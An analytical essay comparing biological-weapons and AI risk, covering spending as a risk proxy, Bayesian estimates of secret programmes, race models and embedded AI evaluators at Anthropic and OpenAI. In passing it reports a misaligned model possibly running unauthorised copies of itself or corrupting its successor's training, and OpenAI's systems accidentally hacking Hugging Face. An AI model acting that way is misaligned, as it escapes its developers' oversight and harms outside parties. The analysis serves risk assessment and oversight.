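In the 1990s the cult Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of millions of dollars and its own laboratories. A virologist trained at Kyoto University led its biological work, and the police largely ignored the cult for years. If $300 million had been available for weapons, it could have funded a state programme of 100 people for 20 years, at $15 million a year. Yet the cult's biological attacks caused no known deaths. It had more success with nerve agents, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed fewer than 20 people.

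An estimate based on the cult's wealth and intentions would have been far too high. Money can buy equipment and pay salaries, but it cannot quickly buy tacit knowledge or a team that works well together. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, attributes many failures to poor organisation. Suppose a project needs both adequate equipment and adequate skill, and has independent chances of 90% and 2% of getting them. Its chance of success is 1.8%. A much bigger budget might raise the chance of adequate equipment to 99%, but the chance of success would still be only about 2%.

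Aum was a single cult working with the technology of its time, so its case does not prove that money never matters. A government can pay for decades of training, which Aum could not. Still, the case shows why a large budget is a weaker warning in biology than in AI. Anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it, along with most of the ability that the money paid for, whereas Aum could not copy a working laboratory team.

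### Why danger per dollar misleads

Scaling one technology's risk estimate by spending is a crude way to estimate the risk from the other. 80,000 Hours cites a forecasting tournament in which the typical estimates for a biological catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 were between 1% and 3%. Suppose the risk is 2%, and that the four countries in the US State Department's findings each had a biological weapons programme of 100 people, at a total cost of $60 million a year. The cost is invented, since nobody knows the real figure.

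The five technology companies' $828 billion is 13,800 times as much. If danger rose in proportion to spending, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be

2% × 13,800 = 27,600%

which is impossible. Working backwards from AI is no better. If AI had a 5% chance of causing such a catastrophe, biology would have a chance of about 1 in 276,000, thousands of times below even the lower of the tournament's two figures.

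The result also depends heavily on the choice of biological spending figure. Dividing by the $27 billion of US biodefence spending gives AI a probability of 61%. 80,000 Hours also cites an estimate that the world spends roughly $130 billion on preventing and controlling disease outbreaks, and dividing by that gives 13%. The method is just as bad when it produces a reasonable-looking number like 13%, because if governments doubled their spending on disease control and the 2% estimate stayed the same, the calculated risk from AI would halve even though nothing about AI had changed.

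The error becomes clear when the missing steps are written out:

probability = spending × capability per dollar × probability of catastrophe per unit of capability

Even this is only an approximation that holds for small probabilities. The shortcut treats the last two terms as the same for both technologies and for every dollar, but they vary widely. A data centre used to answer customers' questions may add no new capability, and Aum got almost none for its money. A unit of capability can't mean the same thing in the two fields, because a more capable AI model may be used almost entirely for harmless work, while a working pandemic weapon has no harmless use. An assessor who could estimate all the terms would have a risk model and no longer need the shortcut.

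### Falling costs

Even within one technology, danger can grow while spending stays flat. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $125 million in two years and $16 million in four, even if chips did not get any cheaper.

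*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from different AI tests on a single scale, also finds that capability rises over time even when training computing power stays the same. In one of its examples, OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, which was released about a month earlier, but used about a fifth of the training computing power.

Leading developers have responded to falling costs by spending more. The cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold each year. The leaders' budgets are therefore a good guide to when a new ability will first appear, but a weaker guide to how soon smaller groups will have it. If an ability is dangerous no matter who has it, the cost of copying last year's best model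 may matter more than record spending on the next one.

The price of making DNA to order has also fallen so far that 80,000 Hours estimates the materials and equipment for recreating or engineering a pathogen cost less than $50,000. Suppose a group's budget pays for one attempt with a 1% chance of success. If the price falls tenfold, the same budget pays for ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, although total spending has not changed.

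That calculation is too pessimistic for a group like Aum. Ten attempts by people who lack the same skill are not independent, because they may all fail for the same reason. Cheaper materials most help people who already have the skill, so the number of skilled people is a better warning sign than the amount of money. The threat could also grow without an unusual budget for investigators to notice, since $50,000 would not stand out in an ordinary laboratory's accounts.

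### What else a large budget can mean

Large investments can pay for safety work as well as increase danger. If a developer keeps the same share of its computing power for safety research, that research grows as fast as everything else. The grants in the AI safety funder bulletin are expected to more than triple in a year, faster than the cloud companies' capital spending has grown. But they amount to only about 0.2% of that spending, and safety research may become harder as models become more capable. The total budget is therefore not enough to determine whether safety work is keeping up.

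Investors pay for expected profits, not for danger. Shares in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value on 30 October 2026, partly because investors worried about the cost of AI infrastructure. If companies cut their spending in response, progress might slow, but existing models would be no safer. Investors' focus on profit is a strong objection to using spending on a field as a measure of risk, but a weaker one to using spending on AI capabilities, because customers value the ability to work for long periods without supervision, and that same ability worries people who fear a loss of control. Biological weapons have no comparable market, so a small budget for them may reflect a shortage of customers more than a low level of danger.

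Comparisons of investment are biased because spending is easiest to record where people work openly. Stanford HAI finds that private investors put 23 times as much into AI in the United States as in China in 2025. But its data leave out Chinese government guidance funds, which combine commercial and political aims and put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. A ranking of countries by recorded investment therefore partly reflects how much each country publishes. The bias is worse when comparing AI with biological weapons, since companies announce their AI spending to impress investors, while governments hide weapons work even from their own auditors, so the recorded amount for weapons work is at best a minimum.

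### Matching the sum to the question

Which investment figure to use depends on what the assessor wants to know. If the result changes for a reason irrelevant to that question, the assessor has usually chosen the wrong figure.

| Question | Sum to use | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| How soon might a dangerous capability appear? | Capability spending, adjusted for falling costs | The date moves closer when one AI company buys another |
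| Is anyone trying to build a weapon? | Weapons spending, or staff and sites if the budget is secret | A boom in medical research looks like an arms race |
| How well could society prevent or limit the harm? | Protection spending, with evidence of what it achieved | Buying more vaccines raises the estimated danger |
| How much would a ban or a pause cost? | Field spending | A technology looks cheap to stop because its weapons budget is small |

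Figures for spending on protection need particular care because the money can go to the wrong threat. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, US biodefence funding rose from about $700 million to about $4 billion in a year. A congressional investigation later found that for a decade nearly half the budget of the national medical stockpile had gone to a single anthrax vaccine. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie wrote that they knew of no quantitative assessment of how almost $13 billion of yearly US health-security spending had reduced the chance of biological attacks or pandemics.

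A shortfall against an official target is also hard to interpret. ASPR (2026) estimated that the United States needs $66.9 billion for vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures from 2025 to 2029, about twice what it would spend at the proposed 2026 level. Officials made the estimate without considering competing priorities, so it does not show how much protection is worth buying.

Even the name of a budget line can mislead. In the 2027 proposal, the line called "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" rises from $10 million to $327 million. ASPR says the increase would pay for making drug ingredients, antibiotics and other medical supplies in the United States. That may help in a pandemic, but an assessor who relied on the name would record a thirtyfold rise in protection, even though ASPR's total budget would fall by $355 million that year.

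## Estimating activity that is kept secret

Recorded spending on biological weapons is at best a minimum, and AI companies rarely publish how they divide their computing power, so assessors have to estimate the hidden activity. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much they should change that estimate when a search finds nothing.

### What silence is worth

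Suppose an assessor thinks a country has a 10% chance of running a secret biological weapons programme. This starting figure is the *prior*. Intelligence agencies then look for the programme. If it exists, they have a 30% chance of finding it (the *detection probability*). If it does not exist, they have a 5% chance of reporting one by mistake (the *false-alarm rate*).

The arithmetic is easiest with 1,000 such countries. About 100 of them have a programme, and the agencies miss 70 of those. The other 900 have none, and the agencies correctly report nothing about 855. They are therefore silent about 925 countries, 70 of which have a programme:

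70 ÷ 925 ≈ 7.6%

Finding nothing lowers the estimate only from 10% to 7.6%. An alarm has a much bigger effect. The agencies raise 30 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so a country they accuse has a 30 in 75 chance of having a programme, or 40%. For a prior p, a detection probability d and a false-alarm rate f, the estimate after silence is

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

| Detection probability | Estimate after silence | Estimate after an alarm |
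|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 40% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 68% |

At a detection probability of 5%, the agencies are as likely to raise an alarm about an innocent country as about a guilty one, so the search gives the assessor no useful information. At 95%, the lack of an alarm is close to proof that a country has no secret activity.

Repeating a weak search can help. Ten yearly searches, each with a 30% chance of success, would lower the estimate to about 0.5% if they were independent and all found nothing. But agencies that use the same satellites and informants every year will probably miss the same building every year, so ten failed searches would provide little more evidence than one.

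### How often intelligence agencies have been wrong

According to Cross and Carus, Western governments seem to have had no idea how large Japan's biological programme was during the Second World War. US intelligence also grossly underestimated the Soviet programme late in the Cold War. A former head of the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the US agencies, considered this their worst failure of the whole period.

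The Soviet bioweapons programme was the largest in history. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* estimates that it had about 65,000 staff in 40 to 50 facilities, more than the 50,000 staff in Shulman's calculation. Many of the sites also made veterinary and pharmaceutical products, which gave them a civilian cover. New scientists learned the purpose of their work in stages, and few ever knew everything their own institute did. No high-level defector escaped until 1989. An estimate that treated the lack of disclosures as evidence that no programme existed would have missed it.

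The opposite error is to treat secrecy as evidence of guilt. During the Second World War, the Allies overestimated how advanced German biological weapons were, and Cross and Carus report that American officials used poorly sourced reports about Germany to justify a programme of their own. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that there could be "no doubt" that Iraq had biological weapons. Koblentz recounts in *Living Weapons* that, after the invasion, investigators found every American allegation about Iraqi biological weapons activity to be wrong.

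There was some basis for suspecting Iraq, because UN inspectors had exposed a weapons programme there after the 1991 Gulf War, despite great efforts to hide it. But governments without weapons programmes also keep secrets, so secrecy is strong evidence of a programme only where governments without one would normally be open. If 95% of governments with a programme would refuse an inspection, and 80% of those without one would too, a refusal raises the estimated probability of a programme from 10% to only 11.7%.

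These four cases are famous because they were failures, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Koblentz thinks that US intelligence on the Soviet programme, and on Iraq before 1991, was better than most people believe. The study of suspected countries cited by Bertherat and colleagues is a better guide. In that study, 23 of the 44 suspicions (52%) were right or probably right, which is not far from the 40% in the example above. But the study leaves out any country that hid a programme so well that nobody suspected it.

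Because estimates of secret activity can be too high or too low, an assessor has no grounds for adding a fixed margin whenever a subject is secret. Secrecy makes the probability of detection uncertain, which widens the range of the estimate. If that probability could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, a prior of 10% falls to between 1.2% and 9.5% when nothing is detected.

### What outsiders can see

According to Smithson, biological weapons sites have few features that a satellite could pick out, and their equipment is much the same as that used to make medicines, dairy products and alcoholic drinks. Cross and Carus explain that small covert programmes are hard to detect because the research looks almost exactly like civilian science. A large military programme is easier to find if it has dedicated units, training exercises and written doctrine.

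Secret nuclear weapons programmes leave more evidence than biological ones. Taiwan may have had both. Cross and Carus note that considerable information exists about its nuclear work, but that reports of a biological programme in the 1970s and 1980s contain no details. Access to sites can make up for some of the difference. Inspectors in Iraq found what satellites could not, which Smithson takes as proof that biological inspections can work.

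Training a leading AI model is much harder to hide. A one-gigawatt data centre uses roughly as much electricity as 800,000 American homes, and builders, power companies, chip suppliers and investors all know about it. A government or company that tried to train one in secret would have to hide the project from all of them or disguise it as an ordinary data centre.

The main weakness of monitoring AI from outside is that a building full of chips looks the same whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training a new model. Its size puts an upper limit on the work inside but reveals little about what the work is. Training a model to a given level of ability also leaves fewer visible signs as training gets cheaper. Within a few years, a project that now needs a huge data centre could fit into rented space that nobody would notice. An assessor should therefore state the date to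 which each detection probability applies.

### What AI companies keep out of view

Four kinds of AI activity leave little trace outside the organisation: unreleased models, internal use of models, safety incidents and classified government work. Internal use matters because a model can do harm before any customer has access to it. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or corrupt the training of its successor. Outside testers have usually examined only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the 2026 attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

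Companies publish risk reports, but the public versions can leave out important doubts. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. The public statement matched the central estimate but omitted the uncertainty, which an assessor needs just as much.

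METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had already found that Anthropic's February report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic relied on a small, loosely worded survey about the use of its models.

Classified work is probably the hardest of the four to assess. The US Department of Defense has announced the value of its contracts with AI developers, but the public learns much less about how the armed forces use the models.

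### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, both companies began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. Six METR staff received access similar to an employee's.

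METR now has more freedom to publish its findings about Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their METR review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the October arrangement lets METR publish its conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still remove confidential information.

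The first large test of this arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR, which took no payment, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

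Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, and it listed in general terms the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they cannot check METR's reasoning. This matters because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

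METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators. Six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models.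 OpenAI can also request redactions in the rest of Transluce's report. The complete version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and it expects to deepen these relationships.

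Both companies choose their evaluators, and Anthropic is also paying its own, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic has said that pooled or government money would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A harder problem to fix is that trade secrets and evidence of risk are often the same facts. Details of how a company trains its models, for example, could help a rival and also explain why a model behaves dangerously. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026).

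Bayes' rule applies to these evaluations as it does to intelligence. The chance that the public hears of a problem is the chance that the evaluator finds it multiplied by the chance that the evaluator is free to publish it. If those are 60% and 50%, the result is 30%. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a clean report would then lower a 10% estimate of the chance of a problem only to 7.6%. For OpenAI's internal-only models, Transluce's chance of being free to publish a specific finding is close to zero, so the public will learn almost nothing from its silence about them. The board committee will be able to draw much stronger conclusions from the full report. The right to disclose redactions helps somewhat, since an evaluator who cannot describe a problem can still warn that the published evidence is incomplete.

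### Turning silence into a range

To estimate whether a secret activity exists, an assessor first lists what outsiders would notice if it did. The assessor then judges how likely they would be to notice it, using past cases where there are any, and calculates how probable the activity still is if no one has noticed anything. The table does this for four activities, each with a prior probability of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detection probabilities are illustrative judgements, and another assessor could reasonably choose different ones.

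| Secret activity | What outsiders might notice | Detection probability | Estimate after silence | Finding that would change it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological programme of 100 people | Unusual purchases, a defector | 10–30% | 7.6–9.5% | An inspection with full access |
| Biological programme of tens of thousands | Closed sites, military units, exercises | 50–90% | 1.2–5.5% | Testimony from a senior defector |
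| Training run for a leading AI model | Chip orders, construction, power use | 90–99% | 0.1–1.2% | A large data centre with no known user |
| Dangerous ability in an unreleased AI model | An incident, a leak, an evaluator's warning | 10–50% | 5.5–9.5% | An unredacted evaluation |

When outsiders have already found some programmes, the assessor can also estimate how many they have missed. If they have found k programmes and each had a detection probability of d, the expected number still hidden is about

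k × (1 − d) ÷ d

The US State Department says that two countries, Russia and North Korea, have offensive biological programmes. If the chance of detecting a programme is 80%, the expected number still hidden is half a programme, and if it is 30%, the expected number is between four and five. The formula assumes that both findings are correct and that all programmes are equally easy to find, but small ones are harder to find, so the true number could be higher. Five hidden programmes of 100 people each would together have less than 1% of the Soviet programme's staff, so the chance of a single large hidden programme matters more to the risk than the exact count.

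The assessor should write down in advance which findings would raise the estimate and which would lower it. Otherwise, they may treat an alarm as proof of a programme and a search that finds nothing as proof that the programme is well hidden. Under Bayes' rule, if an alarm raises the estimate, finding nothing must lower it. In the first example, the agencies have a 7.5% chance of raising an alarm, which would put the estimate at 40%, and a 92.5% chance of finding nothing, which would put it at 7.6%. Weighted by their chances, these estimates average to the 10% prior. An assessor who expects the estimate to rise whatever the search finds has set the prior too low.

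## How secrecy raises or lowers the danger

Secrecy changes the danger itself and also makes estimates of it less certain. It can lower the danger by slowing a project down or keeping methods from spreading, but it can also raise it by hiding mistakes or frightening rivals into taking risks.

### Why hidden programmes work slowly

The best evidence that secrecy slows biological weapons work comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews with former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), she argues that the main obstacle is knowledge, not materials or equipment. Much of that knowledge is tacit, and passing it on can take months of working side by side.

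Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives an example from physics in *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported such high measurements of sapphire's quality that Western scientists suspected them of lying. The method involves hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union broke up, a visiting scientist showed a British laboratory how to grease the thread with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. Even then, the British scientists needed about a year to match the Soviet results.

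Weapons programmes also depend on *communal knowledge*, which is spread across a team so that no member has all of it. Leading civilian virologists at Vector, a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s, needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists to train them. American scientists, who started with nobody to learn from, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that it took them about two decades.

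The usual precautions a covert programme takes to avoid detection get in the way of learning. Managers divide up the work so that scientists do not know who else is involved, and someone who is stuck cannot ask the colleague who has already solved the problem. They also choose staff for loyalty. Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and a dentist ran one of South Africa's facilities. The Soviet and Iraqi programmes and Aum Shinrikyo all punished failure, which led staff to fake results.

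*Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a set of extracts from the book, gives the cost and results of five programmes.

| Programme | Length | Estimated cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 60 years | $35 billion | Working weapons from known diseases, but none from engineered ones |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
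| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | $10 million | Failure at every stage |

The American programme was much more open than the Soviet one. Before it ended in 1969, its scientists could talk to colleagues in universities, companies and allied countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015), a review of the book. By the 1960s the two programmes had made about the same progress, although the Soviet one had started 20 years earlier, which fits the argument that secrecy slows work. But the American programme also failed to produce a weapon that the army wanted, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes this to poor coordination and low priority. Five programmes are too few to separate the effect of secrecy from those of money, politics and management.

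The podcast's host suggested another explanation, that the dictators and cults who want these weapons may be bad at managing science. If so, a well-managed secret programme could do much better. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that secrecy itself forces leaders to put loyalty above competence. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a strong counterexample, because it was highly secret and still succeeded within a few years. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) collects four reviews of the book and her response. One reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, credits the physicist Robert Oppenheimer with keeping bureaucracy to a minimum and getting distant parts of the project to work together.

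Secrecy therefore seems to slow a project more when it keeps colleagues from sharing their work with each other than when it only keeps outsiders from learning about it. An AI company can hide its methods from competitors while its own staff talk freely, so secrecy probably slows AI much less than it slowed the Soviet programme.

Another reviewer, Jacques Hymans, objects that the book has no clear definition of success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a working weapon is one that can cause mass casualties when delivered, and that only the United States and the Soviet Union built one. Hymans's objection still matters for comparing catastrophes because, as he points out, a weapon for killing indiscriminately may be easier to make than one for the battlefield, which has to be predictable and spare friendly troops. Many of the failures in the book were failures to meet an army's requirements,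 so they are weaker evidence that weapons for mass killing are hard to make than that battlefield weapons are.

Hymans also thinks fragmentation may have helped the Soviet programme by giving scientists somewhere to hide from Moscow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees, because the KGB and the Communist Party had representatives in every facility.

She also doubts that AI will remove the knowledge barrier. New tools usually automate one step and create new problems, and beginners can't tell whether a failure is the tool's fault or their own. When an AI system listed tens of thousands of possible chemical weapons, she noted that nobody had made any of them. But she was speaking in the early years of large language models, and her point about beginners is weaker if a newer system can help them work out what went wrong.

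AI could also make secrecy less of a hindrance, even if it taught no one a laboratory skill. Covert programmes need many specialists but have to keep them apart, which hampers their work. If AI let a smaller team do the same work, the team would need fewer barriers between its members and have fewer people who might defect. None of the five programmes had such help, so their record does not show how large this effect would be.

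### Sverdlovsk and 13 years of denial

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit that the military was responsible until 1992. US intelligence had concluded that an accidental release from a weapons facility caused the outbreak, but the Arms Control Association's review describes a debate in the early 1980s that cast doubt on this conclusion.

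After the accident, the Soviet Union finished developing the same anthrax at another site, Stepnogorsk, in the early 1980s, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's response in the roundtable. Hymans adds that the leak might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town. In an open industry, a near miss on that scale would normally lead to an investigation, and other plants would learn from it.

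Suppose a fault gives a plant a 5% chance of a serious leak each year. If the first leak leads to an outside investigation and a repair, that fault causes no more leaks. If officials deny the leak and the plant runs unrepaired for another 13 years, the chance of at least one more is

1 − 0.95^13 ≈ 49%

A secret programme can also fix its own faults, so the real difference may be smaller. But managers can only fix the faults they know about, and staff who fear punishment have a reason to hide mistakes from managers too.

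Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the leak would have killed far less than a tenth of humanity even if the wind had been different. Denying a leak would be much more dangerous if the disease were contagious. An outbreak that doubles every four days grows eightfold in 12 days, so even a short cover-up could make a catastrophe more likely.

AI accidents have so far come to light faster. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face by accident in July 2026, and by late August OpenAI had published a report saying that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This comparison is too favorable to AI, though, because OpenAI had no treaty violation to hide and the victim was a separate company that could report the attack itself. If a model caused the same kind of trouble entirely inside its developer's network, no outside victim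 could report it.

### A race between two teams

Secrecy also affects how careful competitors are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI and notes that the model also suits other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum µ. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

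score = c − s

The team with the higher score always wins and builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The model assumes that teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, both choose complete safety if neither knows any capabilities, even its own. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by 0.005. It would also add a 0.01 chance of disaster if the team won. Since each team wins half the time, the expected loss is also 0.005, and the team gains nothing by cutting safety.

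If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c ÷ (1 + e), which is c ÷ 2 here, so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, the team behind would lose nothing by taking risks, so it drops all its precautions, and the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead.

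| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk of disaster if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 25% | 70% |
| 1.8 and 0.6 | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

Knowing the rival's position makes a close race much more dangerous and an uneven race safer. The averages for two teams come from these formulas, which hold when µ is at least 1 + e:

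only own capability known: (1 + e)² ÷ 3µ² = 4 ÷ 12 ≈ 33%

both capabilities public: e ÷ µ − e² ÷ 3µ² = 1/2 − 1/12 ≈ 42%

Secrecy therefore lowers the average risk at these settings, but can raise it at others. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both teams' capabilities are public. Armstrong and his co-authors also point out that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they would need to agree to slow down.

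### When the stronger team can lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this model but change who wins. In their version a higher score improves a state's chances without guaranteeing victory. If the two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. When m is low, luck matters a great deal. As m grows without limit, the higher score always wins and the results match those of 2013.

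Suppose two equally capable states both choose complete safety, and enmity is 0.9. Each has a 50% chance of winning, worth 1, and a 50% chance of its rival winning, worth 0.1, so its expected value is 0.55. One state now considers cutting its safety level to 0.9.

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning after the cut | Expected value after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| m = 20 | 88% | 0.80 |
| m = 2 | 55% | 0.54 |

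The two papers reach different conclusions about openness because cutting corners on safety brings a large gain in the decisive race, where the higher score always wins, but is not worth the added risk of disaster in the other, where luck plays a large part. In the decisive race, a state that learns its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. That reason is much weaker when luck matters more, and openness then helps because a state that is far behind can see that there is little point in gambling.

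In one simulation, with µ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information was safer than secrecy when m was below about 6 and more dangerous when m was above that. The exact crossing point deserves little weight. If the higher score always wins, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49% at these settings whether capabilities are public or private, so secrecy no longer has an advantage at that extreme.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness is usually low early in a technology's development. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. As success looked more certain, American scientists began to conceal their work and took greater risks.

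The researchers use the missile race of the 1950s as their example of secrecy doing harm. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case shows how a false belief can drive a race, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because building more missiles is different from skipping precautions. The researchers also chose their historical cases to illustrate the model, not to test it.

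Both models suit AI better than biological weapons because they assume everyone is already racing. Most governments have not pursued biological weapons, and openness could help keep it that way by reducing suspicion of rivals.

For AI, the effect of secrecy depends on how decisive the race has become. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, which would have put it in the early stage where openness helps. Progress since then has been much faster, and they treat an expectation of rapid progress as a sign of high decisiveness. By their reasoning, publishing exactly how close the leading developers are to each other has probably become more dangerous. That concern does not apply to publishing safety methods, which need not reveal who is ahead.

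Their paper also gives a reason to share such methods. The basic models assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but an AI developer in second place could cause one too. When the researchers allow for this, the risk rises, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer.

### Keeping a dangerous method from spreading

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.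 Both plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them gave criminals little help.

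Withholding a method is most useful when it is easy to copy. Anyone who has the code for a complete cryptographic attack can run it without long training. Biological methods have been harder to copy. After two groups altered a bird flu virus in experiments that became controversial in 2011, a US advisory board first opposed publication and then changed its mind. A reviewer in the roundtable notes that one of the experiments had taken ten years to prepare and four to carry out. An eight-page paper could not convey all the skill involved.

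Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore opposes restrictions on publishing such research. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* disagrees, partly because future biotechnology may lower the barriers she describes. The disagreement depends on the same uncertainty about AI and tacit knowledge. If AI can supply the missing skill, a published paper becomes more dangerous and withholding it does more good.

A secret method protects people only until someone else finds it, and two companies found weaknesses in cryptography separately. Suppose five other groups are capable of finding them too, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any month. Over the seven months to the end of June 2027, the chance that at least one succeeds is

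1 − 0.99^35 ≈ 30%

If each group's monthly chance is 5%, the result is 83%. Even then, withholding can be worthwhile if it gives defenders a few months to switch. But many organisations will take longer to switch than the two companies, and some may still be exposed when the secret gets out.

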